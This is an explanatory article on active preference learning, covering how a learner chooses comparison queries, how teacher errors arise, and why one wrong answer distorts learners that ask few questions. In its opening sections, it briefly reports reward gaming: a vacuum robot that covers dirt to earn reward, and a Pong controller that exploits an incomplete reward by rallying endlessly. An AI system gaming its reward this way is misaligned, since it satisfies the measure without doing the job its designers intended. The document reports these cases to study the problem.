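# Fewer questions, costlier mistakes: query budgets and teacher error in active preference learning

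## Teaching a machine by comparing its behaviours

Active preference learning teaches a machine a task by asking a person which of two behaviours is better. The machine, usually a robot or a simulation of one, attempts the task twice, and the person, called the teacher, picks the better attempt. With enough answers, the machine learns a controller, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The learning is "active" because the machine chooses pairs whose comparison should teach it the most, rather than drawing pairs at random. Each question is a query, and the number of queries the teacher will answer is the query budget.

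The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward at each step, and adjusts its controller to collect more reward. Ordinarily, someone has to write the reward formula beforehand, using quantities the machine can sense, but preference learning only needs someone who can tell a better attempt from a worse one.

### Why compare

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why rewards are hard to write. First, a machine can collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt can cover the dirt up. Second, the reward often has to guide the machine towards the goal as well as define the goal, and experimenters struggle to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death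 in a cancer-treatment problem, deserve an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms can't handle. Fourth, when a task has several aims, the designer has to decide how much each is worth relative to the others, which nobody may know.

Even a designer who knows what a task should look like can write a reward formula that fails to capture it. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a drone to fly continuous loops. One person wrote a reward formula for the manoeuvre and also judged 1,000 pairs of simulated flights by eye. Excluding ties, the formula matched that person's judgements on 60.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the formula, because smoothness and timing are easy to see but hard to encode. That probably explains most of it, but with a single annotator we cannot tell how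 much came from the formula and how much from mistakes in judging the flights.

The other traditional route is demonstration. Somebody performs the task, and the machine copies the performance or works out what reward would explain it. This fails when nobody can perform the task, as with a robot that has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) considered a harder case, swarm robotics, where many small robots act together. The engineer knows what the swarm should achieve but can neither write a reward for one robot nor show it what to do. Their earlier paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had explained that a teacher who compares behaviours needs to know only whether one comes closer to the goal than another. Another benefit is that the machine can produce every behaviour the teacher sees, whereas it may be unable to reproduce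 a human demonstration.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robots, even a learner trained on perfect scores, computed from the true reward, did much worse than one trained on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues put this down to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes exact scores hard to predict. On Atari video games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than a sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

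### The loop

The version that Christiano and colleagues built runs as follows.

1. The current controller acts in its environment. The record of one run is a trajectory, and the software cuts short clips from it, called segments. Theirs lasted one to two seconds.
2. The teacher watches two segments and marks one as better, or marks them as equally good. A teacher who cannot compare them says so, and the software throws the pair away.
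3. A neural network, the reward model, learns from all the answers so far. It takes in an observation and an action and puts out a number. Training adjusts the network so that the numbers add up to more over the segments the teacher preferred than over the ones the teacher rejected.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the controller, treating the reward model's numbers as the reward. The improved controller behaves differently, which supplies new segments to compare, and the loop starts again.

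The reward model makes this practical. Reinforcement learning of this kind can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no teacher could grade all of it. The reward model scores every step, while the teacher gives feedback on less than 1% of what the machine does.

Collecting answers throughout training also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected every answer at the start, the reward model captured only part of what the task required, because the early clips came from a controller that had not yet reached the interesting situations. Maximising this incomplete reward could produce strange behaviour. In Pong, one controller learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

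Not every system uses a reward model. Wirth and colleagues describe two alternatives. One adjusts the controller directly to fit the preferences. The other learns a model that predicts which of two behaviours the teacher will prefer, without scoring either one. A reward model (older papers call it a utility function) is convenient because existing reinforcement learning algorithms can use it unchanged.

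### From answers to numbers

To learn from a comparison, the software needs a formula that links the reward model's numbers to the teacher's choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over segment A, and R(B) for the sum over segment B. Then

P(teacher prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

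Suppose segment A totals 3 and segment B totals 2. The formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73, so a teacher who fits the model would pick A roughly 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 between the totals raises this to 95 in 100, and a gap of zero lowers it to 50. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the probability, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the outputs to average zero.

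*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of learning, adds a "rationality constant", β, that multiplies both totals. The teacher picks at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always picking the segment with the higher reward as β grows.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the answers the teacher actually gave come out as probable. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss:

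loss = − Σ [ y · log P(A preferred) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred) ]

The sum runs over all answered queries, and y is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and ½ for a tie. In the example above, an answer of A adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer of B adds 1.31. With a gap of 3, the same two answers add 0.05 and 3.05. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction therefore adds a large loss, and training will change the reward model a lot to fit it.

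Under the plain formula, a teacher almost never errs when one segment is far better than the other, but real people make mistakes at some steady rate, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. This limits the loss from any single answer to about 3, whereas an answer that contradicts a gap of 10 between segments would otherwise produce a loss of about 10.

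### What an answer costs

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and the experiments with human teachers needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing. Given these figures, they thought that reducing the amount of feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns.

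They were paying non-experts to watch two-second clips, though, and feedback is harder to get in some other settings. Merk's drone annotator saw 1,064 pairs over 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds a pair, including the machine's training time. The teacher may also have to be an expert. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the cost of good feedback and the shortage of reliable trainers as the two main obstacles to practical use, especially in fields such as healthcare, where expertise is scarce and errors are dangerous.

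*FARPLS* (2024) describes a tool that helps people compare robot trajectories. People who used it gave significantly more consistent answers than people with a plain interface, but they also took significantly longer. In a fixed amount of time, a person can therefore give fewer careful answers than quick ones.

Researchers therefore tried to ask fewer questions. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour and colleagues aimed to learn a good controller from between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. A year later, *APRIL* added active selection to the same method specifically to reduce that number. Lee and colleagues define the field's goal as producing the behaviour the teacher wants with as few queries as possible.

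### How teachers go wrong

An answer is an error if it contradicts the teacher's true preference, and the error rate is the share of answers that are errors. Errors arise in different ways. When designing a learner, it matters whether the error depends on the margin, which is the true difference in quality between the two behaviours, and whether asking again would help.

A slip is an accidental error, such as pressing the wrong key or losing attention for a moment, and doesn't depend on the margin. Lee and colleagues simulate slips with a scripted teacher, a program that answers from a known reward, by flipping 10% of its answers at random. Because slips occur in easy and hard comparisons alike, they produce answers that *Residual Reward Models* (2025) says "no reward function can explain".

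When two behaviours are almost equally good, the teacher is more or less guessing, and the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for this. People do seem to be less consistent on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot answers, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases where they had first found one answer much better, and in 17 of 29 where they had found it slightly better. With so few cases, the difference between those rates could be chance. But participants did not repeat more than a quarter of their strong preferences, and near-ties can hardly account for all of that. Some systems let the teacher decline to judge close calls. Merk's annotator could answer "I can't tell", and the software then replaced the pair.

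A teacher's error can also be persistent, meaning that the teacher repeats it when asked the same question again. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) distinguishes persistent errors from noise that varies independently each time a question is asked. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that this distinction matters because, if the noise is independent, enough repetitions turn a noisy problem into a noise-free one. If a teacher errs independently 20% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 10% but triples the number of queries. If the errors are persistent, the majority answer is still wrong 20% of the time.

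Persistent errors tend to come from what the teacher sees. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of a clip in which a football is barely visible. A teacher who overlooks the ball once will quite likely overlook it again. Merk and colleagues note that an annotator watching a drone sees the shape of its path but not the energy it uses, and that the camera angle affects the annotator's judgement. One scripted teacher in *B-Pref* is short-sighted and gives most weight to the end of each clip. These errors follow a pattern, which makes them harder to filter out than random flips.

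A teacher can also change their mind. In *FARPLS*, people spent less time on each pair as the session went on, which suggests that they were still settling their criteria during the early answers. *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) allows for a teacher whose preferences or understanding of the task can change over time. Such a teacher's early answers are honest, but they become errors because the learner treats all the answers as evidence about one fixed reward.

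A teacher may not even have a preference to contradict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of the kind that developers use to train chatbots. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, the researchers attributed 25 to the absence of any opinion and 14 to opinions made up on the spot. Four looked like confusion about the task, and only one like a genuine view that had not yet settled. This classification rests on judgement, and scores are less reliable than comparisons. The researchers also expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better. But if they are right that some answers reflect no genuine preference, a teacher's "error rate" on those answers has no exact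 meaning.

Asking an annotator the same question twice does not show whether a changed answer was a slip, a guess or a change of mind. It also misses persistent errors, so an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check. Experimenters can count errors exactly only with a scripted teacher, because they wrote its true reward themselves.

### Two demands

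In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour and colleagues say that, to be usable, learning from preferences should take no more than a few dozen judgements. It must also withstand the teacher's mistakes, including the indifferent answers people give when every behaviour shown is equally bad. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder, because a learner that collects fewer answers has fewer to offset a wrong one.

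## How a learner chooses its questions

A learner that will get only a few dozen answers needs to learn a lot from each one. In active selection, the learner scores possible queries by what it would learn from either answer, asks the query with the best score, updates its estimate and starts again. Selection rules differ in how they measure learning and in what they assume about the teacher.

Nearly all of these methods plan only one question ahead. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, note that finding the best whole sequence of queries is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large problems.

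### Halving the version space

Suppose a robot can move at any of 1,000 speeds. The teacher has a favourite and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. The teacher's choice between two neighbouring speeds shows which side the favourite is on. A learner that starts in the middle, by comparing speed 500 with speed 501, rules out half the speeds with one answer. If it keeps halving the remaining speeds, ten answers are enough to find the favourite, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

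*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) extends binary search to candidates with no natural order. In preference learning, the candidates are reward models, and the version space is the set of candidates consistent with every answer so far.

1. For each possible query, count the candidates in the version space that favour behaviour A and those that favour behaviour B.
2. Ask the query that minimises |number favouring A − number favouring B|.
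3. Delete every candidate that disagrees with the teacher's answer, and repeat until one is left.

The rule assumes the teacher is always right. A binary answer isn't guaranteed to remove more than half the candidates, so identifying one of N takes at least log₂ N answers. Doubling the number of candidates adds only one question, and a million candidates require about 20.

Random selection is far slower. To be sure of the favourite speed, the learner has to ask the two comparisons on either side of it, which takes on average about 667 of the 999 possible queries. The first few random answers are useful, but the range still in doubt soon becomes narrow and most random queries fall outside it. After 20 random queries, only about one new query in 11 has an answer the learner can't already predict. Random selection is also slower when an approximate result is enough. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample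 complexity bounds for active learning*, shows that in one-dimensional problems like this, getting the error below ε takes on the order of 1/ε random answers but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. For an error of 1%, that is roughly 100 random answers or 7 chosen ones.

The gap also appears in problems with more dimensions. Jamieson and Nowak's *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) considers a teacher who ranks n objects by their distance from an ideal point in d-dimensional space. With 100 objects in two dimensions, their counting formula gives about 12 million possible rankings, so no method can always succeed with fewer than 24 answers. Random selection needs at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs for a 50% chance of identifying the ranking. Their algorithm goes through the objects in random order and skips any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones, without looking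 for the best split. On average, it needs a number of answers proportional to d log n, so most of the saving in this problem comes from skipping redundant comparisons.

The questions don't have to split the candidates evenly. If every answer leaves at most a share λ of the candidates, then n answers leave at most Nλⁿ of the original N. Cutting 1,000 candidates to one takes 10 answers when λ is 0.5, about 24 when it is 0.75 and 66 when it is 0.9. In each case, the number of answers grows with the logarithm of N.

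Whether any query divides the candidates almost evenly depends on which queries are available. Applied to comparisons, Nowak's argument starts from a pair where most candidates favour the first behaviour. If the two behaviours are swapped, most candidates favour the second. If the software can get from the original pair to the swapped pair through a series of small changes, each of which alters the predictions of only a few candidates, then some pair in the series must divide the candidates almost evenly. A learner with a fixed stock of recorded clips may have no such series.

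In the worst case, halving brings no benefit. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta describes a set of candidates in which each differs from all the others on just one question of its own. Any answer then either rules out a single candidate or, by luck, identifies the right one, so the learner may have to ask every question. Dasgupta also proves that for N equally likely candidates, halving needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many questions as the best strategy. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 28 for 1,000 candidates.

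### Volume removal

A real reward model has continuous parameters, so there are infinitely many candidates and the software can't count them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured their volume instead. They described each trajectory by a list of features, φ, and took the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

R(trajectory) = w · φ(trajectory)

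For a simulated car, the features might be its speed, its heading, its position in the lane and its distance from the next car. The learner has to find the weights, w. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it after each answer.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the selection rule as

choose the query that maximises min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

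P(A | w) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a teacher with weights w would pick A, and E averages over the current distribution of w. If the teacher picks A, each possible w keeps a share P(A | w) of its probability and loses the rest. The average loss is the "volume" that the answer removes. The learner compares queries by the answer that would remove less volume, and chooses the query for which that volume is largest. In practice, the software estimates the averages from a sample of weight vectors (1,000 in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments).

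Sadigh and colleagues found that this rule converged on the right reward faster than non-active methods in simulated driving. The rule allows for a teacher who errs, mostly on close calls. But Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking the teacher to compare a trajectory with itself gets the highest possible score. Under every candidate reward, each answer has a probability of one half, so either answer appears to remove half the volume, although it teaches the learner nothing. They conclude that the method works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck on some other query before it finds this one.

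### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume with information, measured in bits. Entropy, H, is the standard measure of uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Their rule is

choose the query that maximises H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

This is the amount by which the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. The same quantity can be written another way:

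H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about how the teacher will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the teacher's weights exactly, because the teacher might still be unsure. A query scores well when the learner can't predict the answer but the teacher would be sure of it.

To see how this differs from volume removal, suppose half the candidates give A probability p and the other half give B probability p.

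| Probability each half gives its favourite | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal gives these three queries the same score, while information gain gives the pair of identical trajectories the lowest possible score. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) adopted information gain in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* for this reason, and because it had given consistently better results.

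The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If what a query uses up, such as the teacher's time, is measured in the same units as the gain, the learner subtracts it from the query's expected gain and stops once no query comes out above zero.

The calculation relies on an accurate model of the teacher's errors. Mistakes on easy questions are very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a teacher does make them, the answers carry less information than the learner predicts, so it overestimates the value of the queries it chooses. The software also has to solve a new optimisation problem before each query while the teacher waits, so some systems prepare queries in batches.

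### Expected utility of selection

A learner can know the teacher's preferences quite accurately among bad behaviours and still have nothing good to offer. *Expected utility of selection* addresses this. It comes from recommender systems, where the aim is to find a product the customer likes. If x* is the best option so far and x is a new one, then

EUS(x) = E[ max( w · x, w · x* ) ]

EUS is the value the teacher would get by choosing the better of the two options, averaged over the candidates. Suppose x* is worth 5 according to every candidate. One new option is worth 5.1 according to half of them and 4.9 according to the rest, which gives an EUS of 5.05. Another is worth 10 according to a fifth of them and less than 5 according to the others, which gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. Halving would pick the first option because it splits the candidates evenly. EUS picks the second because it might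 be much better.

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that the best set of options to recommend, the one with the highest expected utility of selection (EUS), is also the query whose answer is expected to improve the next recommendation the most. "Myopically" means that the result considers only one query ahead. The basic result assumes a teacher who never errs. The paper also gives worst-case guarantees for teachers who err at a constant rate and for teachers who err more when the options are close in value.

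### APRIL

The 2012 algorithm APRIL applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The teacher watches one new trajectory at a time and says whether it is better than the best one so far. APRIL keeps the preferred trajectory for the next comparison, refits its reward model, and searches for the next controller to try.

Akrour and colleagues control the machine with a neural network that has 37 or 397 parameters. A tiny change to one parameter can completely change the machine's behaviour, so preferences are hard to learn from the parameters. APRIL therefore describes what the machine did. It sorts the sensor and motor readings into clusters and represents each trajectory as a vector, u, of the fractions of time spent in each cluster. The reward is a weighted sum of these fractions, w · u.

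Computing EUS exactly would mean averaging over every weight vector in the version space, which is impractical with so many dimensions. APRIL approximates it by fitting the weights twice for each trajectory it considers. The first fit, w⁺, pretends that the teacher preferred the new trajectory u to the current best u*. The second, w⁻, pretends the opposite. The approximate score of a controller is

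AEUS = E[ (w⁺ · u) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻ · u*) / F(w⁻) ]

where E averages over the trajectories that the controller might produce. F is the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises:

F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C × (total shortfall on the answers)

The shortfall measures how far the weights are from satisfying each answer by a set margin, and C sets the penalty for falling short. A large F means the hypothetical answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, so 1/F is a rough estimate of how likely that answer is.

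Akrour and colleagues first tested the score on an artificial problem, in which the learner searched 1,000 random points for the one that best matched a hidden weight vector. The approximation performed about as well as an estimate of EUS from 10,000 sampled weight vectors. But its advantage over random selection shrank as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

They then ran APRIL on two standard simulated tasks, 101 times each, with scripted teachers.

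- **Mountain car.** The controller accelerates a car forwards or backwards to get it to the top of a hill within 1,000 time steps. The scripted teacher preferred the trajectory that reached the top sooner or, failing that, came closer to it.
- **Cancer treatment.** The controller sets a drug dose each month for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. The scripted teacher preferred the trajectory with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end.

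The main comparison was with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from an expert's demonstration. That method found an optimal controller after 7 rounds on average in mountain car and in the second round in cancer treatment. APRIL caught up after about 15 queries in both tasks, without a demonstration. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, did not catch up within the rounds tested.

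Fifteen binary answers is very little information for learning a controller. But the scripted teachers applied their rules without error, and the noise that Akrour and colleagues added to the cancer task affected the simulated patient, not the answers. They left the effect of wrong answers to future work. They also didn't run APRIL with random query selection on these two tasks, so the results don't show how much of the saving came from choosing the queries well.

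The paper uses a version space even though a teacher's answers are likely to be noisy, which could in principle leave no weight vector that agrees with all of them. A footnote states the assumption that the version space isn't empty, because the number of answers is always small compared with the number of clusters.

When there are more weights to adjust than answers to satisfy, the software can nearly always find weights that fit every answer, including the wrong ones. The version space is then non-empty, but it may not contain the teacher's true weights. With so few answers, a mistake usually doesn't contradict any of the others, so the learner gets no sign of it.

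### Maximum regret

Different weights can lead to the same behaviour. A car that cares slightly more about speed than another may still take the same path, and a question that separates the two sets of weights is wasted. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore score a query by how bad it would be to confuse the two behaviours. They work with costs, where lower is better. If path P is the best path under weights w_P, and path Q is the best under w_Q, then the regret of P under w_Q is

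r(w_P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / cost of Q under w_Q

The learner shows the teacher the pair with the largest r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P). Suppose P costs 30 and Q costs 10 under w_Q, while P costs 10 and Q costs 12 under w_P. The two ratios are 3 and 1.2, so the pair scores 4.2. If two paths cost nearly the same under both sets of weights, the pair scores close to 2, the minimum.

Wilde and colleagues give two versions. If the teacher never errs, both sets of weights, w_P and w_Q, must agree with every answer so far. If the teacher may err, the learner multiplies the score by their current probabilities. In their experiments, the learner assumed that each answer was right with probability 0.85, no matter how close the comparison was.

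Wilde and colleagues compared the second version with information gain over 10 queries, repeating each experiment 200 times with simulated teachers. On a driving task with four features, the two rules did equally well. On a harder version with more features, maximum regret found a path close to the best after eight queries in three quarters of the runs, while information gain made little progress after the sixth. The gap was widest in a task where a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five queries, while the paths found with information gain still cost about 15% more than the best on average after eight. This comparison is less reliable than the other two because the researchers had to adapt the information gain method, whose usual random paths worked very badly on this task.

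### Disagreement within an ensemble

The rules above, apart from halving, mostly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. When the reward model is a neural network with many thousands of parameters, keeping track of a full probability distribution over them is impractical. A common substitute is an ensemble, which is a handful of networks trained on the same answers from different starting points. Christiano and colleagues used one to choose their queries. Each network k predicts the probability P_k that the teacher will prefer A, and the rule is

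choose the query that maximises the variance of P₁, P₂, …, P_K

If five networks predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.10. If all five predict 0.5, the variance is zero, so the learner won't ask about a pair when every network gives each option an even chance. In this respect the rule resembles information gain, but it is much cruder, because five networks are a small sample of all the reward models that could fit the answers. The networks have also learned from the same answers, so they can all make the same wrong prediction. Bıyık and Sadigh add that using deep reinforcement learning with this kind of rule can increase the number of queries required.

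### Certain answers and evidence

Halving treats each answer as certain and permanently removes any candidate that contradicts one. The error-free versions of EUS and maximum regret do the same. APRIL comes close, because it justifies using a version space by assuming that some set of weights satisfies every answer, but its fitting procedure can violate an answer when the gain outweighs the penalty.

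Volume removal, information gain, the probabilistic version of maximum regret and the ensemble treat an answer as evidence, so a candidate that contradicts it becomes less likely but isn't eliminated. Nowak's version of halving does this too. It multiplies the weight of each candidate that agrees with an answer by 1 − β and the weight of each that disagrees by β, where β is between 0 and ½. Suppose β = 0.2 and the true candidate and a false one started with equal weight. A wrong answer that the false candidate agrees with leaves the true one with a quarter of the false one's weight, and one later answer that only the true candidate agrees with makes them equal again. Nowak's guarantee for this version assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover persistent errors.

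Even a learner that treats answers as evidence may not recover easily from a wrong one. Wilde and colleagues multiply a contradicted candidate's weight by 0.15, whether the comparison was close or obvious. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the factor depends on how far ahead the candidate put the rejected behaviour. A lead of 5 gives a factor of 0.007, which almost deletes the candidate. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the factor at 0.05 or above.

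## Why a wrong answer weighs more when answers are few

Active selection looks for queries whose answers will change the reward model a lot, so a wrong answer to one of them can move the model far in the wrong direction. *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (2020), which trains a classifier on simulation data, notes that in active learning generally, wrong labels are especially harmful because the learner selects the examples with the greatest effect on its accuracy.

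A wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward model, skew the fit when there are few other answers to offset it, or lead the learner to ask the wrong questions next. A small example shows all three effects.

### One mistake in ten questions

Suppose a teacher trades speed against smoothness, and a number w between 0 and 1 gives the weight of speed. At the start, every value of w is equally likely. Suppose also that for any value t, the learner can find a faster behaviour and a smoother one such that the teacher prefers the faster one exactly when w is above t. The learner can then use each query to ask whether w is above or below t. It sets t to the midpoint of the remaining range and makes a hard cut, meaning that it discards every value the answer contradicts.

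Ten correct answers shrink the range to 1/1,024 of its original width. If the learner then estimates w as the midpoint of the remaining range, its average error is about 0.0002.

Now suppose w is 0.3 and the teacher gets only the first question wrong, answering "above" at 0.5. The learner discards everything below 0.5 and asks at 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625. The teacher correctly answers "below" every time. After nine correct answers, the estimate is 0.5005, still 0.2 away from w.

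If only answer k is wrong, the estimate ends up right beside the k-th split point, because the later answers move it as close to w as the remaining range allows, and that range ends at the split. On average, the estimate is off by about 2^−(k+1), so early mistakes cause by far the largest errors.

| Which answer is wrong | Mean miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 |
| Tenth | 0.001 |
| Fifth | 0.016 |
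| Second | 0.13 |
| First | 0.25 |

If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten answers is wrong. The mean miss across all possible patterns of mistakes is 0.055, more than 200 times what it would be without errors. More than half of that mean comes from the 10% of runs in which the first answer is wrong.

A learner could instead ask at ten random values of t and pick the estimate that disagrees with the fewest answers. The ten values divide the range into 11 gaps with an average width of about 0.09. Without errors, this learner misses w by 0.042 on average, about 170 times worse than bisection. But a wrong answer does little harm. Suppose w is 0.3, the learner has asked at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 among other places, and the teacher wrongly answers "above" at 0.6. An estimate that agreed with this answer would contradict the correct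 answers at 0.4 and 0.5, so the estimate doesn't move. Only a mistake at one of the two nearest values on each side of w can move it, and then only by a gap or two. If the learner breaks ties at random, one wrong answer raises the mean miss from 0.042 to about 0.07.

### What a hard cut discards

The same thing happens with more complicated reward models. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a batch of answers contains one false preference, a learner that makes hard cuts permanently loses the true reward model, whether that model is a neural network or a weighted sum. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) call this brittleness. They point out that "a single mishap" is enough, and that it can come from a modelling failure or a numerical approximation as well as from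 the teacher.

Asking more questions makes this particular problem worse. At an error rate of 10%, the true reward model has a 35% chance of remaining after ten hard cuts and 0.5% after fifty.

A mistake can go unnoticed because there are few answers, as with APRIL. Active selection also helps to hide it, because the learner asks only questions on which the surviving candidates disagree, so some candidates survive whatever the teacher says. In the bisection example, the nine correct answers never contradict the mistaken one. A random question at 0.4 would have exposed the mistake, because the learner was certain that w was above 0.5 and the teacher would have answered "below". Active selection skips that question because the learner already seems to know the answer. Redundant questions are the main reason random selection is slow, but they also check earlier answers.

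A learner can guard against wrong answers by discarding candidates less readily. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), most active learning algorithms that tolerate noise remove a candidate only after it has made significantly more mistakes than some of its rivals. Deciding how many more is difficult. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) describes a balance between shrinking the version space quickly and avoiding the "irreversible risk" of eliminating the best candidate.

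Xie and colleagues handle this by counting votes within each batch. If a batch has ten answers and the designer allows for 20% errors, a candidate survives if it agrees with at least eight answers. The true reward model therefore survives any batch with at most two wrong answers. They tested this on a simulated walking robot with 20% false answers. The robot did much worse when the learner made no allowance for errors than when it allowed for 20%. Allowing for 30% instead of 20% made little difference. Since only the allowance changed, this is good evidence that elimination itself does harm, although each setting had only five runs.

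The guarantee holds only if every batch stays within the error limit. If a teacher errs independently on 20% of queries, about a third of ten-answer batches will contain three or more errors. A higher limit protects against this, but each batch then removes fewer candidates, and Xie and colleagues expect the learner to need more queries.

### The weight of one answer in a fit

Even if the learner never rules anything out and fits a model to all the answers it receives, a wrong answer shifts the fit more when there are few others.

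Statisticians measure this with leverage. In linear regression, an observation's leverage is how far the fitted value at that point moves when the recorded value there changes by one unit. The leverages add up to the number of parameters (MathWorld, *Leverage*), so with d parameters and n answers, the average leverage is d/n.

| Parameters (d) | Answers (n) | Average leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
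| 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

When the leverage is 1, the model reproduces every answer exactly, including the wrong ones. With 20 answers, changing one moves its own fitted value by half the size of the change, on average, while with 1,000 answers the fitted value hardly moves.

The choice of queries can shift leverage from one answer to another, but it can't change the total. Active selection therefore raises the average leverage only by letting the learner stop after fewer answers.

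Preferences are binary, so the right model for them is logistic regression, which is what the Bradley-Terry formula becomes when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let x be the difference between the features of behaviours A and B, and let y be 1 if the teacher picked A and −1 if the teacher picked B. *DIVINE* (2021) derives an approximation for what happens when one answer flips from y to −y. The method comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which estimates the effect of a single training example without refitting the model. The weights change by about

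change in weights ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹ · y · x

H is the average, over all the queries, of P(A preferred) · P(B preferred) · x xᵀ. It measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their best values, and therefore how tightly the answers constrain the weights.

The formula is simple because the model's probabilities cancel out. During fitting, each answer pulls the weights with a strength equal to the probability the model gives to the opposite answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, the right answer pulls the weights one way with strength 1 − p, and the wrong answer pulls them the other way with strength p. Swapping one for the other therefore always changes the pull by (1 − p) + p = 1.

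Suppose the reward has a single weight, and A has one more unit of the feature than B in every query. If the teacher picks A in 15 queries out of 20, the fitted weight is 1.10. If one of those 15 answers flips to B, the formula predicts that the weight will fall by 0.27, and refitting the model gives a fall of 0.25. With fifty times as many answers, 750 out of 1,000 for A, one flip changes the weight by only 0.005, about a fiftieth as much.

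The approximation is least accurate when a single answer has the most influence. Breheny warns in course notes on regression that one-step approximations like this one can be quite far from the true value when one point has a very large influence. In the example, if the teacher had picked A in 19 of 20 queries, the formula would predict a change of 1.05 after one flip, but the real change would be 0.75.

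### How a mistake affects later queries

In an ordinary dataset, a wrong label affects only the fit, but in active learning it can also affect what is asked next, because the fitted model chooses the questions. Gupta, Sahu and Lin (2019), in *Noisy Batch Active Learning with Deterministic Annealing*, describe this as a problem at the start of training, when a model with little data misjudges which examples are worth labelling. On images of handwritten digits, they found that existing active learning methods got worse as the model became more uncertain and as the labels became noisier.

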